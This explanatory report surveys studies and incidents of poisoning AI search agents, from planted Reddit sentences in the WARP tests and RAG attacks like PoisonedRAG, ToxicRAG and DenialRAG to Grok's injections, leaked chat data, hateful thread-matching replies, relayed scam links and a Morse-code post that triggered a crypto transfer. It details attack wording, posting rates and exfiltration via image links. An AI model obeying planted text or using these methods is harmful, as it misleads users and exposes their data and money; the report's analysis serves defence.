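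The researchers studied deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. Three of these agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, are open systems whose searches they could record. All three used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave them 176 questions on 11 topics, including how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract, which cryptocurrency to buy and where to eat Mexican food near Austin. Most questions within a topic were rewordings of one another.

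User-generated content (UGC) made up 16.7% of the pages Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. Reddit supplied more than half of it for each agent. Some UGC pages also recurred across questions, which is more useful to an attacker. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a UGC page that appeared for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions that compared a Roomba with a Dyson vacuum cleaner. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 of these recurring pages, so a single comment could affect both.

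### What a sentence on one page could do

Zhang and colleagues placed a program between each agent and the search engine instead of posting anything on the live web. Whenever a search returned the page they had chosen, the program added a sentence of about 13 words to the result before the agent read it. The sentence promoted something that didn't exist, such as a restaurant or a dating app. It was a planted claim because it contained no command. If the search didn't return the page, the agent saw the ordinary results.

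For each agent and topic, they chose the UGC page that had appeared most often in the agent's earlier searches. They then counted how often the altered page came back (exposure) and how often the report mentioned the invented name:

| Agent | Exposure | Mentions given exposure | Mentions in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

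These are the two factors from the formula for a planted post. For Co-STORM,

0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307

so of every 1,000 reports, about 606 would draw on a search that returned the altered page, and 307 would mention the invented name. No report mentioned the name without exposure. The paper's abstract can give a higher impression, because it describes the range of 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the attacker's text. In the detailed results, this is the share that mentioned the invented name among reports with exposure. Across all reports, the share was 22–37%.

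A citation was a poor sign of whether the attack had worked. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time its search returned it, but mentioned the invented name in only about half of those reports. The page still contained the content that made it worth citing. A mention isn't always a strong endorsement either. One report on Mexican food listed several real restaurants before adding the invented one as highly recommended, while another report called the invented dating app the top choice.

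When the researchers altered three pages per topic, exposure rose to 66–88%, and the invented name appeared in 33–46% of all reports. In the most aggressive version, they altered every result from a subreddit (one of Reddit's topic communities) or the equivalent section of another site. The name then appeared in 51.4% of STORM's reports but only 20.0% of OmniThink's. OmniThink's figure was slightly lower than with one altered page, although its exposure had risen to 86.4%. OmniThink keeps only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, and the extra pages may have been less relevant.

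Longer sentences also worked better in a separate test on Xfinity cancellations. A sentence of about eight words got the invented service into 15.4% of Co-STORM's exposed reports, one of about 13 words into 72.2%, and one of about 21 words into all of them. Triedman said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that a short text can be especially convincing to a language model if it closely resembles the question. The exact percentages are unstable, though, since a sentence of about 13 words on the same topic succeeded in only 41.2% of Co-STORM's exposed reports in the main experiment.

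### How far to trust the simulated edits

Several choices in the main experiment favoured the attacker. The agents read only the search engine's snippet for each page, about 25 words long, and the program always added the planted sentence to it. A real search engine's snippet might leave out a new comment at the bottom of a long thread, so the true exposure to a single comment could be much lower than 57–76%.

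Zhang and colleagues addressed part of this problem by giving the agents full Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, the least favourable place for the attack. They altered three pages per topic. The planted text made up at most 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, but the invented name still appeared in 30–53% of the exposed reports and 18–31% of all reports.

The researchers also chose their target pages from records of the agents' searches. An attacker could get the same information by running an open agent, but would have to use public search results or the links in a commercial product's answers to guess which pages the product retrieves. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, which was already a small, cheap model at the time. They didn't test a stronger model, which might be less likely to accept a name that appears on only one page.

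They also didn't measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation or whether the same pages would still rank highly weeks later. Their tests of possible defences were discouraging.

### Which questions were easiest to reach

Results varied widely by topic. When an agent's search returned the altered page, reports on alternatives to AAA, the American roadside assistance club, mentioned the invented company in 66.7% of cases for Co-STORM and 100% for STORM. For cryptocurrency, the rates were 30% for Co-STORM and zero for STORM. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown towing company blends into a list of local firms, while the model applies more scrutiny to an unknown currency. Most topics had only 11 questions, so one report could change a rate by nine percentage points or more.

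Questions about supplements for building muscle or losing weight rarely brought up the same UGC page twice, and exposure to the attack was close to zero. The researchers thought other sources, such as the websites of health authorities, dominated the results for weight loss. That is the opposite of a data void, and it protected users without any special defence.

But supplements as a topic were still vulnerable. The researchers collected 460 questions from Reddit communities about supplements and experimental drugs, keeping only those about substances with little or no authoritative evidence behind them. They had a language model reword them as questions to a research agent. In the planted text, a supposed user reported being disappointed by the substance and doing better on another, which didn't exist. Co-STORM's searches returned the altered page for 99 of the 460 questions, and 46 reports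 mentioned the fake compound.

This second test is probably the better guide to how an attack would affect real users. Co-STORM mentioned the invented name in 46.5% of exposed reports, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment, but the share of reports exposed fell from 60.6% to 21.5%. The main experiment used rewordings of a few questions, while these 460 questions covered many substances and situations, so a single page matched fewer of them. Overall, 10% of reports mentioned the name. On a popular topic, that would still affect many people, and here the harm could be physical.

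### Attempts on real communities

In June 2026, moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community for supplements and experimental medicine, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies were using the community to influence AI search engines, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reported that people could still discuss these subjects in weekly threads.

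A moderator told 404 Media about a user who posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses and asked for advice about their cholesterol. After the thread had attracted comments, the user edited the post to add a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking for it. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments. If so, they created a popular thread themselves and then added the advertisement, so they didn't need to find a suitable existing thread.

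These reports show that moderators see the attempts and have to deal with them, but not that any chatbot recommended the products. Reddit told 404 Media that it had 20 years of experience removing manipulated content and would ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them.

### Commercial research products

Zhang and colleagues only examined which sources OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research cited for the same 176 questions, because attacking the two products would have meant publishing false claims on the live web. UGC accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%), but only 3 of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). Gemini cited at least one UGC page repeatedly in every topic, and it cited one video, about cancelling Xfinity, 19 times.

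An attacker would therefore have many more opportunities in Gemini's reports. OpenAI's product is not necessarily safe, since it may read UGC pages without citing them. The result also may not apply to OpenAI's other products. Zhang and colleagues mention an industry analysis of more than 4 billion citations in which Reddit was the most cited website across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity.

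They also discuss *Exposing citation vulnerabilities in generative engines* (2025), a study of political questions by Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that between 7% and 30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easy for outsiders to modify. Those sources were open to the kind of edit that WARP simulates, and people have strong motives to make such edits on political subjects. Mochizuki and colleagues didn't plant any text, so their study measures the opportunity for an attack but not how often one would succeed.

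### From web pages to a live feed

An assistant that searches X retrieves posts, most of which are about as short as the snippets in the WARP experiment. A short post is likely to reach the model whole, so an attacker doesn't have to worry about which extract the search engine will choose. All the other results are user-generated too, whereas the agents in the WARP study got more than three-quarters of their pages from other kinds of sites, some of which would have offered better information.

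A post on X can also take effect sooner than a comment on a Reddit thread. The comment has to stay up until the search engine visits the page again, which gives moderators time to remove it. X searches its own posts, so the delay is presumably much shorter.

A Reddit thread can rank well for months, but in an X search sorted by "Latest", newer posts displace a planted one. If a search returns the *k* newest matching posts and other people publish *r* matching posts an hour, a planted post stays in the results for about *k*/*r* hours. An attacker who always wants one there has to publish about *r*/*k* posts an hour. If *k* is 20 and people publish 600 matching posts an hour during a storm, each planted post lasts two minutes, and the attacker needs 30 an hour. With the same *k*, a planted post about a ferry that people mention twice an hour lasts ten hours.

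A single account can therefore easily keep its posts at the top of a newest-first feed on a quiet topic. Doing the same on a busy topic takes a steady stream of posts, which X is more likely to notice. Breaking news is a brief exception. In the first minutes after an accident, even a common place name can be a data void, because many people are asking what happened and hardly anyone knows.

Sorting by "Top" makes posts on X more like the web pages in the WARP study, because a popular post can stay near the top for longer. An attacker can't add words to someone else's post but can reply to it, and Grok may read the reply if it fetches the thread. Nobody appears to have published exposure rates for planted posts on X under either setting. The WARP figures for how often a model mentions a planted claim once exposed to it are a rough guide to what a small model does with a short claim. The exposure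 figures don't carry over to X because they depend on how Google ranks pages.

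## What a planted post does once the model reads it

Once a search returns a planted post, the attacker often needs to do nothing more. In the WARP experiments, a planted claim got the invented name into 38–51% of the reports with exposure. Stelzer's haiku showed that a planted instruction can also work.

### How a model tells who is speaking

The software around a chat model tags each part of the context window as coming from the operator, the user, the model's own reasoning or a tool such as a search. Developers train models to obey the operator and the user, and to treat tool output only as information. But the tags are only more tokens, and nothing in the format enforces the distinction between sources.

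Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models keep these roles apart. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the words never changed, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then put messages from real chatbot users inside tool tags. Four open models still represented this text much as they would a user's message, because it sounded like one. The probe gave it a 76–88% probability of being the user's and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

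This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages and varied only the text around it, for example by stating that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the group with the lowest probe scores for user-likeness succeeded 2% of the time, and the group with the highest scores succeeded 70% of the time. Stelzer's message, which was laid out as if a user had typed it, fits this pattern. Outsiders can't test whether the same mechanism explains his result, because they lack the access to Grok's internals that a probe needs.

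### Planted instructions in Rehberger's tests of Grok

In December 2024, two months before Stelzer's post, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* how Grok responded to planted instructions. In the simplest test, he asked Grok to summarise another user's post that contained instructions. Instead of a summary, Grok printed the text and emoji the instructions specified. Grok also followed instructions placed in an image, a PDF and invisible characters. Rehberger pointed Grok at the material himself, so it was certain to read it, and he showed individual results without success rates.

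In a second test, two users got different answers from the same document. While Rehberger was testing, xAI began putting each user's name, X handle and region in the system prompt of every conversation. An attacker can write an instruction that applies only to a certain person, but the model can follow it only if its context window identifies the user.

Rehberger's document was a PDF about Albert Einstein. When a user called Mike asked for a summary, Grok correctly told him that Einstein was born in Ulm, Germany. When Johann asked, Grok said that Einstein was born in Seattle and had claimed the Earth was flat. It ignored other instructions in the file for Elon Musk and for users in Canada. According to Willison's short comment on the tests, *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, the flat-Earth line depended on the user's name and the false birthplace on a location in the US. Someone planting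 a document could therefore target a whole country as well as one person.

Like Phantom's triggers, such an attack is hard to discover by testing. Anyone who checks the target's complaint about a false answer by asking the same question from another account gets a correct answer.

Rehberger also used planted instructions to extract data from users' chats. Grok's answers could include images by linking to their web addresses, and the X app for iOS loaded these images automatically from any server. His instructions made Grok write an image address that pointed to his own server and contained text from the user's chat. When the app tried to load the image, it sent him that text without the user clicking on anything. Grok's web version did not have this flaw.

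xAI's team at first said it couldn't reproduce the leak. A few weeks later, Rehberger's original demonstration stopped working, though he couldn't tell whether xAI had meant to fix it. He then found a way around the change, and three consenting users reproduced the new version at the first attempt. By then the system prompt contained personal details, so even a new conversation had something to leak. The attacker also learned the user's IP address.

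xAI closed all of Rehberger's reports as "Informational" and told him the leak had no practical impact. A day or two after he published, it changed its position in part. Grok stopped including the chat history and username in the first image address of an attack, but the app still loaded images from other companies' servers, and Rehberger thought that later turns of the conversation might still leak. In January 2025 xAI released a separate Grok app for iOS with the same flaw. These tests are almost two years old, and they don't show how xAI's current apps behave.

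### PoisonedRAG and planted claims

A planted claim only has to pass as evidence; it doesn't rely on the model confusing who is speaking. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) worked out the retrieval and generation conditions that Mu and colleagues still use. Their attack meets each condition with a separate piece of text.

To meet the generation condition, the researchers had GPT-4 write about 30 words supporting a false answer. They then gave a model only this text, and if the model didn't repeat the false answer, they had GPT-4 write another. On average, one to three attempts were enough. To meet the retrieval condition, they put the target question in front of the text so that the combined text would closely match it. This would hardly look odd on a social platform, where many people open a post with a question and then answer it.

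In the main experiment, the attacker planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. PaLM 2, then one of Google's large models, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. But the system retrieved only five texts per question, and 96% of those were the attacker's, so PaLM 2 usually had nothing else to read. The result is good evidence that a model will accept a false claim when all the text it reads supports the claim. Getting a model to accept one false post among dozens would be much harder for an attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer.

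Zou and colleagues also tried planting instructions to give the false answer. These succeeded on 62% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 97% for claims, but the search had found fewer of the instructions. On a second set of questions, where the search returned nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, instructions succeeded 93% of the time and claims 99%. Much of the first gap therefore probably came from retrieval rather than from how PaLM 2 responded to the two kinds of text.

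### ToxicRAG and attacks with a single text

Later attacks try to succeed with a single planted text. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that plants one document for each question and presents the false answer as a recent change in what experts accept. A language model writes the document, using up to 220 words by default. The document begins with the correct answer as the one people used to accept, describes invented events that overturned it, and names up to 15 authorities that supposedly endorse the new answer.

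One example is the question of who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise. The planted document claims that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected an old mistake, and that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant, who was also in the film. Before planting a document, the attacker checks whether a model that reads only that document gives the false answer. If it doesn't, the attacker has the text revised, up to twice. Changing the number of revisions or authorities cited made little difference.

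Lu and colleagues tested four small open models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, with 100 questions from each of three standard collections:

| Question set | Genuine passages in the collection | ToxicRAG success | One PoisonedRAG text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 86–91% | 30–46% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 74–80% | 22–46% |
| MS MARCO | 9,139 | 61–63% | 34–43% |

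The ranges cover the four models. A coherent story evidently had a much larger effect than a bare assertion, although each attack ran only once and on its own sample of questions.

The collections were tiny. For Natural Questions, the 100 planted documents made up nearly half of everything the search could return, so the test says little about whether a planted text would be found among millions. The MS MARCO result is more informative about what happens after exposure. A planted document of any kind reached the top five for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded for at least 61%. If success depended on exposure, the models gave the false answer in at least

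0.61 / 0.66 ≈ 92%

of the cases in which they saw the relevant document. Small models, it seems, rarely resist this kind of story.

The effect is less certain for larger models and for short posts. ToxicRAG worked best with documents of about 150–250 words, which is longer than most posts on X. The same DeepSeek model wrote the attacks and judged whether they succeeded, though three people checked a sample of its judgments.

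### What makes a false claim persuasive

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, examined which features of a persuasive false text mattered. Earlier attackers had mostly avoided mentioning the correct answer, presumably because doing so might prompt the model to rely on its training. DenialRAG names the correct answer and explains why it is supposedly wrong. In one example, about a television season with 23 episodes, the planted text (at most 100 words) claims there were 24 and attributes the "misconception" to old summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

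The full text succeeded on 75% of questions, averaged over three question sets and four models. Without the denial, success fell to 58%. A version that replaced the explanation with one sentence of denial still reached 71%, so this technique, unlike ToxicRAG's long story, would fit in a short post. Moving the denial to the end cut success to 63%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model has more chance to recover the correct answer if the denial comes late.

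*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduced a related technique, CorruptRAG, in which the planted text describes the correct answer as outdated. This removes the contradiction between the post and the model's training. If a post says the ferry company has changed its timetable, the model may have learned the old timetable correctly, but it can't use that to refute the post because the supposed change happened after its training ended.

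The apparent source of a claim also affects how much weight a model gives it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. The models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Between two social media accounts, they favoured the one with more followers. This preference offers only limited protection in an X search, where most of the results come from social media users.

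Repetition reversed the ranking, with all 13 models favouring a social media user's version over the government's when the same user's version appeared twice. The average shift was 30 percentage points, compared with 34 when a second user repeated the claim. When Schuster and colleagues named both users above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points. The models apparently reacted much more to repeated text than to the number of people who vouched for it. An attacker could exploit this with copies of one post, although the study used multiple-choice questions and did not let the models reason step by step.

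### When the claim conflicts with what the model knows

A model can follow a post that contradicts what it learned in training, especially if the post is well written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which models kept their learned answer 47% of the time, and a 2024 study in which they followed the contradictory text 96% of the time. The results differ because the 2021 researchers only swapped one name for another in an existing passage, while the 2024 researchers used fluent passages that supported the false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) likewise attributes the earlier resistance to crude substitutions.

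Plausible false text can still mislead a recent model. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that relied on knowledge from its training, but 33.7% when it also read highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which retrieved text was less likely to persuade models about facts that change over time or are in dispute than about stable ones. This distinction predicted persuasion better than a fact's popularity did. A possible reason is that the training data already contain several versions of a changeable fact, so one more has less effect. The finding doesn't contradict the success of the "outdated" claim, because it compares kinds of facts and not ways of wording a falsehood. But it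 is a reason to doubt that changeable facts are always the easiest target.

For breaking news, the model has no memory to fall back on. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, recreated this situation with four invented worlds, containing 15,476 articles about things that don't exist. The models could search and read as much as they liked. In half of the runs, the researchers put one plausible false article at the top of the first search results:

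| Answers correct | Ordinary search | False article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The article contained false claims but no commands, and several other articles had the correct information. The models did little extra searching to find it. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with the false article present and 6.45 without it, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. The questions were answerable, since people who used the same search tool on a small sample of them got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it.

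Shah and Ozgur always put the false article first, so their results don't show what it would do further down the list. They also counted all wrong answers, not only those that repeated the planted claim. These OpenAI models are all at least a year old, and a newer one may check its sources more carefully. Even so, their test is closer to asking about a fresh event on X than a test about well-known facts would be.

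### How newer models differ on commands and claims

The best direct comparison comes from Zhurekbay and colleagues, who tried planted instructions and planted claims on the same eight models. The attacker planted one text for each question, and the model read the top five results. The table averages three question sets for six of the models:

| Model | Instruction to give the false answer | Claim stated as fact | Claim that the correct answer is outdated | Claim that denies the correct answer |
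|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 67% | 77% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 34% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 47% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 54% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 41% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 37% | 43% | 52% | 52% |

Newer models weren't consistently safer. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against all four kinds of text. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the attack success rate fell by 39 percentage points for instructions but by only about 6 for claims that the correct answer was outdated. It fell by more than that for other claims. GPT-5.5's greater resistance to commands gave it little protection against false updates, which don't contain commands.

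In the file-upload attacks that Ye and colleagues tested on OpenAI models from 2025, a plain command in a web page succeeded only 0–2% of the time on all but one model. By contrast, GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI also released in 2025, obeyed 88% of the instructions in the table. The difference probably comes from what the command asks for. An instruction to send a secret file to a stranger resembles attacks that developers train models to refuse, while an instruction to answer the user's question in a certain way looks like help with the task. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks rather than by recognising that the text has no authority. They found that adding text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised the file-upload attack's success rate to 56–70%.

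The percentages in the table may be too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted a model as fooled whenever its response contained the false answer's exact words, even if the model was rejecting that answer. Zou and colleagues used the same scoring method in 2024, and GPT-4's rate fell from 97% to 92% when they checked the responses by hand. The error could be larger for newer models if they discuss conflicting sources more often. It could also be larger for claims than for instructions, since a model may discuss both answers when a claim names both.

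Neither this comparison nor ToxicRAG included Grok. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested Grok 4, but with the false detail in the user's question, not in a retrieved page. All four chatbots in that test answered 88–96% of ordinary news questions correctly. When the question contained a false detail, Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 got 19%. Grok 4 was therefore better than GPT-5 at noticing a user's mistake, but the test doesn't show how either would treat the same falsehood in a post they retrieved.

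## Threads, profiles and public replies on the platform itself

Most of the attacks described so far produce an answer that one person reads. Grok also replies publicly to posts on X. Between July 2025 and August 2026, four incidents on X involved text that Grok took from threads, videos and profiles.

### What a reply bot adds to a private chatbot

When a user mentions @grok beneath someone's post, the Grok account replies publicly in the same thread. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that requests for Grok to check a post are "almost always a bare 'is this true?'", so Grok has to get the subject from the post.

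A mention therefore makes it much easier for an attacker to get a planted post into Grok's context window. When someone asks an ordinary question, the post has to compete in search results. But when someone asks Grok about the post itself, the post enters the context window with the question, so exposure is close to 1. Whoever posted the false ferry report would not need a rare keyword or a lucky ranking, only readers who doubt the report enough to ask Grok about it. Grok can still search for evidence against the claim, but the attacker's text is in the context window whatever the search finds.

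An attacker may also be able to add text to someone else's thread by replying before anyone mentions Grok. There is usually time to do this, since the median mention came 5.18 hours after the thread began in data that Bobek and colleagues collected in spring 2025. If Grok fetches the thread, it would get the attacker's reply too, though outsiders can't see which posts the Grok account reads for a given mention. Grok can also read account profiles and the details attached to a video, which human readers rarely check.

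Grok's reply may be the only check on a post for some hours. Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to respond, while Community Notes, the system in which X users write corrections and rate each other's, took a median of 21 hours to produce a note that raters found helpful. Among posts that received both a Grok request and such a note, the request came first in 85.7% of cases. Bobek and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the replies were, but they cite a 2026 study in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only 54.5% of the time.

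The median reply had only 44 views and no likes. But in *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok, and Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes. The two studies sampled threads differently, but the gap is probably mostly due to a few replies under very popular posts, which pull the average up. An attacker who wants an audience will aim for those threads.

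In all four incidents, as far as the reports show, Grok received the text from the thread, post or profile that the user pointed it to, so none depended on a search ranking. The incidents are evidence of how Grok handles hostile text once it has it, but they don't show how often an X search would return such text in response to an unrelated question.

### July 2025: instructions to match the thread

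At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the code behind the Grok account on X. During the 16 hours the change was live, the account posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), some of the Nazi references came in reply to people who hadn't asked for them. xAI apologised and said the update had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

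The input was ordinary thread text. xAI said the update had mistakenly restored old instructions. Grok was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. It was also to keep its replies engaging, as a human would, and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. If the earlier posts in a thread were hateful, Grok now had an instruction from xAI to sound like them, so nobody had to plant a command. In the statement, which Willison reproduced on his blog, xAI said that Grok had prioritized "adhering to prior posts in the thread" over responding responsibly or refusing.

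xAI said it had identified the harmful lines through ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. Outsiders have only its word for the result. On 9 July Musk had given a somewhat different explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". That puts the blame on the people asking questions, whereas the apology also blames the posts above them. Both could be right, since the same people often write the posts and ask the questions.

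The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the explanation a flimsy excuse and attributed the behaviour to Musk's efforts to build his political views into the model. The apology partly supports this criticism, because the line about political correctness is unrelated to matching a thread.

Grok also matched its users' tone outside those 16 hours. Migliarini and colleagues ran an automated classifier over the Grok replies they had collected from March to early October 2025, and it flagged 366 of them (0.09%) as toxic. They read the flagged replies and found that these were commonly caused by users asking Grok to play a character, or swearing at it and getting an answer in the same style. One insulting reply refers to 17 March 2025 as "today", so the July update can't explain all of Grok's abuse.

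The true rate is probably higher, because X may have deleted the worst replies before the researchers could collect them. The classifier found no identity attacks (abuse aimed at a group such as a religion), even though the period included 8 July. Deletions are a likely reason, and the researchers had also roughly halved their sampling that month.

xAI removed the old instructions. While it worked on the problem, the account for a time replied only with images or not at all, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*, and the company said it would block hate speech before Grok could post it. The revised prompt told Grok to assume that opinions from X users and the media were biased.

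xAI's later explanation of the surname search concerned a separate fault, in which Grok 4 went looking for text about itself. On 8 July the thread had already supplied the text.

### September 2025: links beneath promoted videos

X doesn't allow links in promoted posts, which advertisers pay to show to more people. In September 2025 Nati Tal of the security company Guardio reported that scammers were using Grok to get around this rule, a method he called "Grokking".

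The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) describes how scammers got Grok to publish their links. They promoted videos, using adult content as bait, and hid a link in the small "From:" field below the video player, which X apparently didn't scan. An account then replied to the post and asked Grok where the video came from. Grok read the field and included the link in its public answer. According to Digitpatrox's *Threat actors abuse X’s Grok AI to spread malicious links*, the scammers themselves probably asked the question.

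The links led to fake CAPTCHA pages, which imitate the tests websites use to keep out bots, and to software that steals information. Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days. Each account published hundreds or even thousands of similar posts until X suspended it.

WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, called the scam indirect prompt injection. That label doesn't fit well, because the field needed to contain only a link, not an instruction. The person who mentioned Grok prompted the reply by asking an ordinary question. A model trained to ignore every instruction in a post would still have published the link, which was the obvious answer to the question.

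X applied its own rule inconsistently by checking the advertisement for links but letting its bot publish a link taken from the same advertisement. In SecureWorld's *Hackers Exploit Grok AI to Spread Malware Through Promoted Ads* (2025), Chad Cragle of the security company Deepwatch said platforms should extend their scanning to hidden fields. Here that could have stopped known malicious links without changing the model. ForkLog (2025) reported that Tal had told X about the problem, but X doesn't appear to have announced a fix.

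### How much authority a reply lends

Tal thought the scam was especially dangerous because the link now came from what he called the "system-trusted Grok account". A reader who would avoid a link from an unknown advertiser might click on one from the platform's own assistant. He also expected Grok's repetition of the link to improve the link's reputation with search engines.

No one has published a measurement of either effect. Notebookcheck's *Scammers are using X's Grok AI to spread malicious links* gives Tal's figure of 100,000 to more than 5 million impressions, but that counts views of the promoted posts. Some viewers will have scrolled past without opening the replies, and the number who clicked Grok's link is unknown.

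Migliarini and colleagues likewise argue that Grok's replies carry "implicit authority". They found that users often asked Grok to referee political arguments, for example to choose between candidates for president of Nigeria. But the researchers inferred this authority from how people asked and did not survey readers. Within the same thread, Grok's posts received an estimated 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts. Readers can believe an answer without liking or replying to it, so the lower engagement doesn't refute the argument, but it does suggest that people who consult Grok treat it more like a reference book than a respected member of the conversation.

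A scammer can profit even if few readers trust Grok. In a hypothetical example where 1 million people see a promoted post, 2% of them read Grok's reply and 1% of those click on the link, the scammer gets 200 visitors.

### March 2026: mentions become a paid feature

In March 2026 X restricted mentions of Grok in threads to paying subscribers. Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) reported that the change appeared to take effect on Thursday, 12 March. Premium and Premium+, the two subscriptions that include the feature, cost $8 and $40 a month, according to vc.ru, a Russian technology site. GameRevolution's *X Restricts Access To ‘Ask Grok’ to Premium Users* reported that free users could still open Grok in its own tab on X or at grok.com.

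The limit applies to the people who ask Grok questions, so a free account can still write a false post, reply in a thread or fill in a profile, and wait for a subscriber to ask about it. The wait will usually be longer because fewer people can ask. Bobek and colleagues found that only 11% of people who mentioned Grok once, and 13% of those who did so repeatedly, had verified accounts. X mostly gives verification to paying subscribers, so the limit would probably have shut out the large majority of the people in their sample. Their figures, and those of Migliarini and colleagues, come from before the limit, when anyone could use the feature.

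The limit adds a cost for attackers who ask the chatbot questions themselves. Subscriptions for three hundred accounts like those in the link scam would cost $2,400 a month, and each suspension would waste a payment. Scammers who already pay to promote their posts might accept that cost, or use one subscribed account to ask beneath many posts. An $8 subscription would hardly deter someone hoping to steal a large sum with a single message.

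### May 2026: a decoded message that moved money

Less than two months later, on 4 May 2026, a bot on X called Bankrbot moved 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB out of a wallet associated with Grok, apparently because of a public reply Grok had posted. Bankrbot trades and sends cryptocurrency when users ask it to in ordinary language. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) put the value of the transfer at roughly $155,000 to $200,000.

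Grok had a wallet because Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, automatically creates one for every X account that interacts with it. A Bankr developer known as 0xDeployer said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Bankrbot could therefore treat a post from the Grok account as an order from the wallet's owner. The thief only had to get Grok to post the right sentence publicly, and didn't need the wallet's private key, the secret code that normally authorises a transfer.

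The blockchain, the public ledger of such payments, and a post by Bankrbot both record the transfer. The events that led to it are reconstructed, because the attacker's post is gone and CryptoSlate could not examine it. According to the accounts that CryptoSlate gathered, the post contained a message in Morse code, surrounded by other clutter. Grok reportedly decoded the message and replied in plain English, mentioning Bankrbot and asking it to send the money, which Bankrbot did.

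It is also unclear how Grok's wallet got a digital membership certificate that reportedly gave it wider powers to make transfers. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) says the attacker reportedly sent the certificate to the wallet beforehand. CryptoSlate says only that the attacker had found it there. If the attacker did send it, the theft took some preparation and some knowledge of how Bankr worked.

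The failure at Bankr is better documented. According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of the bot ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing harmful instructions to another. The developers then rewrote the bot and left this block out. Bankr has since added a stronger block and pointed users to a setting that stops the bot from acting on X replies for their account.

Grok's part would have been harmless almost anywhere else, since decoding Morse code is a reasonable request for an assistant. The attacker gave Grok the message directly, but it reached Bankrbot through Grok's reply, which was a post by someone else. The theft therefore resembles an indirect prompt injection in which Grok wrote the planted text. The difference is that Bankrbot was built to act on such posts, so it didn't have to mistake information for a command.

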